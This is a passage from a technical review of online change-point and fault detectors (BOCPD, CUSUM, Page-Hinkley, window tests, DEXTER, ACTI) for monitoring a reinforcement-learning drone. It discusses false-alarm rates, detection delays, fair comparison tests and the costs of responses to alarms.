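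Altamirano, Briol and Knoblauch (2023), in *Robust and Scalable Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, solved the speed problem with a different robust update. It gives less weight to extreme values when estimating a run's parameters and has exact formulas, which made it more than ten times faster than the earlier robust method. They compared it with standard BOCPD on ten simulated streams of 600 values with six changes and 2 per cent outliers:

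| | Robust | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Share of detections that were real | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Share of changes detected | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Average delay in steps | 1.64 | 1.05 |

Altamirano and colleagues conclude that making the method robust does not delay detection, although the average delay was 0.6 steps longer. With only ten streams and widely varying delays, this difference could be due to chance or a real slowdown. They also set one parameter using the complete data stream, which an online monitor does not have. A designer would have to set it from nominal data, although the results were not very sensitive to it.

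In 2013, a false report of explosions at the White House made the Dow Jones index drop 150 points within seconds and then recover, a disturbance similar to a brief sensor error. Standard BOCPD detected three change points that day, while the robust version detected none.

Yiu and colleagues found a much larger delay in a related model, which stores past regimes and can return to them. They prove that reducing an outlier's effect on the parameter estimates is not enough, because the outlier can still make the model create a new regime. Their method therefore decides on regimes one batch of values at a time. On simulated data with isolated outliers, batches of two raised the share of detections that were real from 0.55 to 0.96 and the average delay from 0.2 to 3.4 steps. On the well-log record, which has bursts of outliers, batches of 21 gave the best predictions. They raised the delay from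 19 to 78 steps, but the share of real detections only from 0.41 to 0.47. The "real" changes in that record came from an offline version of their own model, so the well-log figures measure agreement with that model.

Some delay is unavoidable if outliers can take any value. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, derive limits for any detector when up to a fraction ε of the values are arbitrary. Even for a huge jump, the delay is on the order of

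$$\frac{\log(\Delta/\alpha)}{\log(1/\epsilon)}$$

steps, where Δ is the number of values before the change and α is the allowed probability of a false alarm. With Δ = 100 and both α and ε equal to 0.01, this is 2 steps, up to a constant factor. One extreme value could be an outlier, so the detector has to wait for more. Small shifts can be undetectable however long the detector waits. If all that is known about the ordinary noise is that its variance is finite, the limit is about √ε noise standard deviations, again up to a constant. For 1 per cent outliers that is 0.1.

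For a drone that acts ten times a second, two or three extra steps take less than half a second. That delay is probably acceptable in exchange for robustness if isolated bad readings are common. Waiting for a burst of 20 bad values to pass would take at least two seconds, which may be too long near an obstacle.

### Harmless changes

If an operator redirects the drone from a goal 50 steps away to one 80 steps away, the value falls from 0.61 to 0.45. It falls by the same amount if a false position makes the original goal seem 80 steps away. The run-length plot shows the same clean drop in both cases, so an alarm indicates that something changed, but not what changed or whether the change is dangerous.

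The monitor can allow for a new goal if it receives the operator's command. Since the goal is part of the critic's input, it can evaluate the current state under the old and new goals and subtract the difference, −0.16 in this case, from later deviations. Any further drop still counts as evidence of a fault. This takes one extra evaluation of the critic and works only if the critic is accurate for both goals. Restarting the monitor is simpler, but if a fault begins with the new goal, the monitor may treat the faulty level as normal.

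An unusual but legitimate mission has no such command to correct for. If nominal flights start 80 to 120 steps from the goal, their first values lie between 0.30 and 0.45. A flight that starts 150 steps away has a first value of 0.22 and can trigger an alarm at take-off. Adding long flights to the nominal data prevents this, but a single baseline for all flights has a larger variance and hides smaller faults. Separate baselines for short and long flights avoid that problem but need enough recorded flights of each kind. A policy update also changes the values, so it requires a new baseline. Ordinary disturbances, such as the stumbles of the simulated walker in BAPR, can affect the values in the same way as a fault.

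False alarms matter most when faults are rare. Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a fault, the monitor detects every fault, and 5 per cent of normal flights cause an alarm. Every 1,000 flights then produce about 50 false alarms and one real one, so only about 2 per cent of alarms indicate a fault. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* warns that false alarms cause unnecessary shutdowns and lead operators to ignore alerts, while missed faults allow hazardous operation to continue. One compromise is to slow the drone after an alarm, check its position against another sensor, and switch to the backup controller only if the two disagree. This check adds delay and cannot confirm a fault that leaves the position reading correct, such as a damaged rotor.

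## Testing the monitor against simpler detectors

A monitor that misses some faults and reacts to harmless changes is worth installing only if it beats simpler detectors on the same flights. Panda and Guo do not say how they tuned the other methods, so their comparison does not show whether it does. A convincing test would compare detection delays at equal false alarm rates, on flights not used for tuning.

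### Designing the test

The monitor combines a signal (the critic's value estimates) with a detector (BOCPD), and a good result could come from either. A designer can separate their contributions by running every detector on every signal. If a simple test on the value estimates does as well as BOCPD, the critic is useful but the Bayesian calculation is not. If BOCPD does as well on the measured distance to the goal as on the value estimates, the critic adds nothing.

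The test flights should cover several kinds of shift:

- a sudden false position, and a slow slide to the same point
- a false position at the same distance from the goal, which leaves the value unchanged
- a heavier load, a damaged rotor and a stuck actuator
- a harmless change, such as a new goal

The test should include each fault at several sizes, including the smallest that endangers the mission, and vary when the fault starts. The designer has to fix the sizes before running any detector, because sizes chosen afterwards could favour one detector. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* set fault sizes by measuring how much each setting changed the agent's trajectories, without using detector scores. Of 54 combinations of fault and task, 15 failed this screening, some because a higher setting had a smaller effect. Only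 four faults passed in all six tasks.

Each faulty flight also needs a matching fault-free flight with the same random seed, to cancel the normal drift in scores described earlier. In the same study, the scores of eight of 15 detectors drifted this way on fault-free episodes. In a pilot experiment with one policy and no matching flights, giving a detector the agent's actions appeared to improve its score by 0.09. With matching flights and ten separately trained policies per task, the improvement was 0.01. A test of a critic monitor should likewise train several critics, since all flights with one critic share its peculiarities.

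The designer then uses the nominal missions set aside for calibration to set each detector's threshold so that all have the same false-alarm probability per mission, and checks that probability on held-out nominal missions. The results should give the share of faults detected in time separately from the detection delay for those faults. With 100 faulty flights per detector, a difference between 90 and 80 per cent detected is about two standard errors, so measuring a smaller difference as reliably takes more flights.

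### False alarms per step and per mission

A monitor that raises a false alarm on one normal step in 1,000 is correct on 99.9 per cent of normal steps. The figure of 39 per cent for a 500-step mission, given earlier for independent alarms, comes from

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{500} \approx 0.39$$

| False alarms per step | Accuracy on normal steps | Normal missions with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | Practically all |
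| 0.001 | 99.9% | 39% |
| 0.0001 | 99.99% | 4.9% |
| 0.00002 | 99.998% | 1.0% |

In practice, false alarms tend to cluster. If each one lasts ten steps, a rate of 0.001 per step means one burst every 10,000 steps, which affects about 5 per cent of missions instead of the 39 per cent expected if alarms were independent. The designer therefore has to count interrupted missions directly, because the per-step rate does not determine how many there will be.

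False alarms also shorten the measured delay. A detector that ignores its input and raises an alarm with probability p at each step has an average delay of about 1/p steps. Any reported delay should be well below 1/p.

### CUSUM and Page-Hinkley

CUSUM is the most important rival because it needs little computation and has strong guarantees. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, give its standard form. Let p₀ and p₁ be the distributions before and after the change. At each step, the program calculates

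$$L_t = \log\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)}, \qquad W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + L_t)$$

and raises an alarm when W exceeds a threshold h. Normal values push W down towards zero, while values from after the change push it up.

Setting h = log(1/α) keeps the average time to a false alarm at 1/α steps or more. For small α, the worst-case average delay is about log(1/α) divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. For independent normal values and a jump of δ noise standard deviations, this divergence is again δ²/2. A false alarm on 1 per cent of 500-step missions corresponds to α = 1/50,000 and h = 10.8, so a jump of one standard deviation takes about 22 steps to detect.

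For the same jump, the rough formula for BOCPD gave a delay of only 9 steps with a hazard of 0.01. But the two delays come with very different false alarm rates, so the shorter one does not show that BOCPD is faster. With the worked example's settings, noise alone made the most probable run length fall about once every 2,900 steps.

In fact the two methods use nearly the same evidence. CUSUM's score equals the largest total of L over all possible starting times s, or zero if every total is negative. If the new mean is known and the hazard H is small, BOCPD's odds that a change has occurred are roughly a sum over the same starting times:

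$$W_t = \max\Big(0,\; \max_{s \le t} \sum_{i=s}^{t} L_i\Big), \qquad \text{odds}_t \approx H \sum_{s \le t} \exp\Big(\sum_{i=s}^{t} L_i\Big)$$

After a clear jump, one starting time often dominates the sum, so we would not expect the two methods' delays to differ much when both use the correct jump size.

Assuming the wrong jump size hurts CUSUM more than BOCPD, which averages over many possible sizes through its prior. If CUSUM is tuned to a jump of two standard deviations and the actual jump is one, the log-likelihood ratio L averages 2 × 1 − 2²/2 = 0 after the jump, and the CUSUM statistic W rises only by chance. A fair test should therefore include at least two CUSUMs, one tuned to small jumps and one to large ones, with a joint false alarm rate equal to BOCPD's.

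The Page-Hinkley test is CUSUM with a running average in place of a known nominal mean. To detect a fall, it calculates

$$m_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} (\bar{x}_i - x_i - k), \qquad PH_t = m_t - \min_{0 \le i \le t} m_i$$

where x̄ᵢ is the average of the first i values, k is a tolerance and m₀ = 0. It raises an alarm when PH exceeds a threshold. The test needs no nominal mean, but the running average absorbs the change. If a fault begins after 20 values, the average has moved halfway to the new level 20 steps later.

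Raw value estimates are a particularly poor input for the Page-Hinkley test. Between 100 and 50 steps from the goal, an exact critic's value climbs from 0.37 to 0.61, but its running average reaches only 0.48. A false position that makes the goal appear 80 steps away lowers the value to 0.45, which is 0.03 below that average. If Panda and Guo ran the test on raw Q-values, this could explain its poor result. The test would have a much better chance of detecting the false position if it ran on deviations from a nominal profile.

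### Sliding windows and 300 alarms

A sliding-window Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares recent values with slightly older ones. If F_A(x) and F_B(x) are the shares of older and recent values at or below x, the test statistic is

$$D = \sup_x |F_A(x) - F_B(x)|$$

The test makes no assumption about the shape of the distributions, so it can detect a change in spread as well as in level. Its weakness is that the window length is fixed. A short window contains too little data to reveal a small shift, while a long one delays detection. Once both windows lie after the change, the difference between them disappears.

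The September 2026 study *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* used this test on rewards during training. One agent sees the colour of a goal and sends a message to another, which has to move to the goal. Training lasted 40,000 episodes, and halfway through, the researchers changed either the reward or the colours of the landmarks. Their detector, PPR, averages the last eight episode returns, measures how strongly this average has been changing, and applies the window test to the result. They also tried the test on the averaged and raw returns separately. The table gives means over three training runs with a changed reward.

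| Input to the window test | Alarms before the change | Episodes per alarm | Delay in episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw returns | 0 | | 18,424 in one run, missed in two |
| Averaged returns | 298 | 67 | 104 |
| PPR | 10.7 | 1,870 | 251 |

The test on averaged returns had a delay less than half as long as PPR's, but a detector that raised alarms at random, once every 67 episodes on average, would have an average delay of 67 episodes. After the change of colours, the test's delay was 52 episodes, with 300 earlier alarms. Neither delay is clear evidence that the test responded to the change. PPR probably did respond, because its delay is far below its average gap between alarms.

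The researchers chose PPR's settings after comparing several on the colour-change runs. Averaging ten returns instead of eight left the number of early alarms at 8.3 but raised the delay from 262 episodes to 1,100. With only three runs per setting, some of PPR's advantage may be due to chance. Some early alarms may also reflect real changes in the returns as the agents learned.

The settings of the window test explain the other two results. With ten recent values and a significance level of 0.0002, D has to exceed 0.92. If the older sample also has ten values, D is always a multiple of 0.1, so an alarm requires D to equal 1, which happens only when all the recent values lie above all the older ones or all lie below them. For independent values the probability of this is 2 in 184,756, or about 0.2 false alarms in 20,000 episodes, consistent with the near-absence of alarms on raw returns. Neighbouring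 averages of eight returns share seven of them, so the averages change slowly and the values in the two windows often don't overlap. Smoothing a critic's values before a window test would cause the same problem unless the designer recalibrates the threshold on smoothed nominal data.

### The test for falling rewards

*Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* derives a test for signals whose variance and correlations change during an episode. Let X be the vector of rewards in the period under test, Σ their covariance matrix on nominal episodes, and **1** a vector of ones. The test calculates

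$$s = \mathbf{1}^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1} X$$

and reports deterioration when s falls below a threshold. If the rewards are jointly normal and all fall by the same amount, no other test with the same false-alarm probability detects the fall more often.

The test improves on a plain mean because of how it weights the rewards. Suppose an episode has two independent rewards with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A plain mean weights them equally, so noise in the second hides a fall in the first. The test gives them weights of 1 and 0.01, and needs about 1/25 as many episodes to detect a small, equal fall in both rewards with the same reliability.

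A second version tests for a fall at only some time steps. It subtracts the nominal mean from X, multiplies the result by Σ⁻¹ and adds up a chosen fraction of the entries, taking the lowest ones. Either version can run before an episode ends by using the part of Σ that covers the steps so far.

An ordinary significance threshold would produce too many false alarms under repeated testing. The study's bootstrap method therefore draws complete nominal episodes at random and joins them into a long artificial run. It applies every test at every scheduled time and records the smallest p-value. After many repetitions, it sets the threshold so that only 5 per cent of the artificial runs would raise an alarm. In three simulated tasks, the actual false-alarm rates were close to the target of 5 per cent per 30 or 50 episodes. The 50-episode target is equivalent to about 0.1 per cent per episode.

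The weighted test failed when an important assumption did not hold. Lengthening the pole in the pendulum task lowered some rewards but slightly raised the ones with the largest weights. Running the second version alongside a plain mean and Hotelling's test, a standard test for a change in several means at once, gave reasonable results in every scenario. The bootstrap accounts for all three tests together, so combining them does not raise the false alarm rate.

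The method works on any episodic signal, including deviations in a critic's value, which it can monitor without rewards. This makes it a strong baseline to compare with BOCPD on a fleet that flies similar missions. But it needs a good estimate of Σ, which is harder to get when flights differ in length.

### What BOCPD adds and costs

BOCPD gives a probability for every possible starting time of the current segment, whereas CUSUM gives a single estimate, the last time W was zero. The full distribution helps when someone has to decide which part of a flight log to distrust or how much training data to discard. BOCPD also needs no fixed window. It adapts to repeated changes because each new segment becomes the baseline for the next, while CUSUM needs a reset and a new reference level after each change. Adapting to repeated changes matters little, though, if a backup controller takes over at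 the first alarm.

BOCPD's main drawback is the number of assumptions it requires. It needs a hazard rate, a prior for new segments and a model of noise and correlation, and a poor choice of any of them can delay detection or cause false alarms. A basic CUSUM on standardised deviations needs only a tolerance and a threshold. Computation is a smaller concern on a 500-step flight, although CUSUM needs only 500 simple updates. If two CUSUMs match BOCPD at the same false alarm rate per mission, and nobody needs the distribution over starting times, CUSUM is the better choice.

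### Detectors of observations and transitions

Other detectors don't use the critic. They look for unusual observations or movements. In 2024, Nasvytis and colleagues introduced DEXTER, which calculates hundreds of statistics over the last ten steps of each sensor reading and uses a set of random decision trees to score how unusual they are. In one test, the noise changed from independent to correlated but stayed the same size. DEXTER scored 0.89 and 0.83 on two versions of this test, where guessing would score 0.5. PEDM, a set of networks that predict the next state, scored 0.51 and 0.50. Two change-point detectors designed for several data streams scored between 0.64 and 0.79.

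With CUSUM added, DEXTER detected these changes after an average of 20 and 28 steps, while PEDM with CUSUM never detected them within the episode. Nasvytis and colleagues aimed for a false alarm in 1 per cent of episodes, and the episode is the right unit for this rate. However, their printed algorithm lets the running total go below zero during calibration but not during use. For a total with no average drift, this mismatch roughly doubles the false alarm rate, to about 2 per cent.

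*DEEDEE*, from Aljaafari and colleagues, replaces DEXTER's statistics with two. Its abstract describes a mean over each episode, but the algorithm uses ten-step windows, so it can run during a flight. DEEDEE trained in about 2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER, and matched or beat it in 17 of 24 tests with correlated noise. On a simulated robot arm with severe faults, PEDM scored at least 0.95 in four of five tests, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72. A prediction model like PEDM therefore works better when movement changes a lot. The results include only separation scores, not detection delays.

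A detector can separate faulty steps from nominal ones well and still raise its alarm late. In Mittag and colleagues' lander benchmark, PEDM had the best average separation score, 0.874, but its average delay was 272 steps out of a possible 334. Its threshold was the highest score on nominal validation data, and many faulty steps scored below that. When a fault scaled up the lander's movements, PEDM scored 0.927 with a delay of 297 steps, while a detector based on simple statistics over a window scored 0.899 with a delay of 27 steps. The two detectors used different rules to set their thresholds, so these delays do not show which would be faster at the same false alarm rate.

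CUSUM averaged 0.495 on the lander, no better than guessing. It accumulated deviations of the observations from a fixed reference, and a lander's position and speed change throughout a normal descent. This result is weak evidence of how CUSUM would perform if the designer first removed the normal trend from the signal.

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) extended the benchmark to six tasks and 15 detectors. Its new detector, ACTI, takes the comparison of forward and reversed movements mentioned earlier and averages it over 20 steps. The table shows average results for four kinds of fault.

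| Detector | Monitors | Separation score | Delay in steps | Median time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTI | Movements | 0.958 | 11 | 1.7 µs |
| PEDM | Movements | 0.917 | 13 | 222 µs |
| DEXTER | Observations over a window | 0.905 | 46 | 18 ms |
| DEXTER with CUSUM | Observations over a window | 0.900 | 132 | 18 ms |
| CUSUM | Observations | 0.740 | 183 | 2.6 µs |

For most of these detectors, about 5 per cent of normal steps scored above the threshold. If those false alarms were independent, one would occur about every 20 steps, so a delay of 11 or 13 steps is weaker evidence of good detection than it appears. The threshold for DEXTER with CUSUM was set using the highest score in each normal episode, with the aim of raising false alarms in 5 per cent of episodes. This stricter threshold interrupts far fewer missions, but it also partly explains the longer delay.

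ACTI's score of 0.958 would also be less useful at a strict threshold. If the detector's scores on normal and faulty steps follow normal distributions with equal variance, 0.958 implies that their means are 2.4 standard deviations apart. If false alarms are also independent across steps, a threshold that allows them in 1 per cent of 500-step missions would catch only about 5 per cent of faulty steps. The detector could still find a lasting fault, but it would take many more than 11 steps.

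Comparing each ACTI score with normal scores from the same time step, instead of one overall average, shortened the detection delay by 16 steps and raised the separation score by 0.009. This supports the nominal profile recommended earlier for value estimates. In some episodes, the study changed only the rewards. The movement detectors' scores stayed the same because those detectors do not receive rewards, while a CUSUM that did receive them detected the change.

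None of these four studies includes BOCPD or monitors a critic's values. Adding both to the lander benchmark would take little programming. A new detector needs only one function that learns from nominal trajectories and another that scores a new trajectory. Mittag and colleagues also released the trained Q-network. Five of their nine faults alter the recorded observations after the flight, so the lander never reacts to them. The other four, which are applied during flight, would be a better test for a critic monitor.

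### Prediction error and discarded experience

*Changepoint-Aware World Models*, the other September 2026 study, applies CUSUM to the prediction error of a learned model of the environment. The program standardises each error using the mean and standard deviation of the previous 100 readings, leaving out the most recent. It then updates

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5)$$

and raises an alarm when S exceeds 8. If the readings were independent and normal with a known mean and variance, false alarms would be at least 3,000 readings apart on average. The moving baseline and some smoothing of the errors make this only a rough guide.

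In three runs with a simulated walking robot, the detector raised an alarm 200 to 1,000 frames after gravity doubled, which is two to ten readings at one reading every 100 frames. It gave no false alarms before the shift. If these runs followed the study's usual schedule, that covers about 1,000 readings, so the false alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent per reading.

After an alarm, the agent kept only the latest 10,000 of its roughly 150,000 stored steps. When the researchers triggered this response at the known time of the shift, the average return later settled at 459, compared with 256 for an agent that kept everything. After a milder increase in gravity, the agent that discarded data recovered to only about 716, compared with about 900 for the agent that kept it, because the old experience was still useful. After a false alarm, all of the discarded experience would still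 be useful.

### How the response limits false alarms

The tolerable false alarm rate depends on what an alarm triggers. Let q be the probability of a fault on a flight, L the loss from an undetected fault and C the cost of the response. If the monitor catches every fault in time and the response prevents the loss, false alarms cancel the benefit when their probability per mission reaches about

$$\alpha_{\max} \approx q\left(\frac{L}{C} - 1\right)$$

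Suppose one flight in 1,000 has a fault and the backup controller responds to every alarm by landing the drone. If a crash costs 100 times as much as an abandoned mission, a monitor that catches every fault stops being worthwhile when false alarms end about 10 per cent of missions. If a crash costs ten times as much, that limit is 0.9 per cent. A real monitor misses some faults, so its limit is lower, and the target false-alarm rate should be well below that limit.

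Switching to a second position sensor may cause almost no loss. The formula can then give a limit above 1, so even an alarm on every flight would be acceptable. The remaining restrictions are the second sensor's accuracy and any disturbance during the switch. For this response, the monitor can use a low threshold and react quickly.

Retraining needs a much stricter limit on false alarms, because a false alarm can discard useful experience and the designer then has to recalibrate the monitor. But retraining can usually wait for evidence from several flights, so a designer can test flight averages with a limit such as 5 per cent per 50 flights. A drone with all three responses needs three thresholds, each calibrated on nominal missions for its own false alarm rate.
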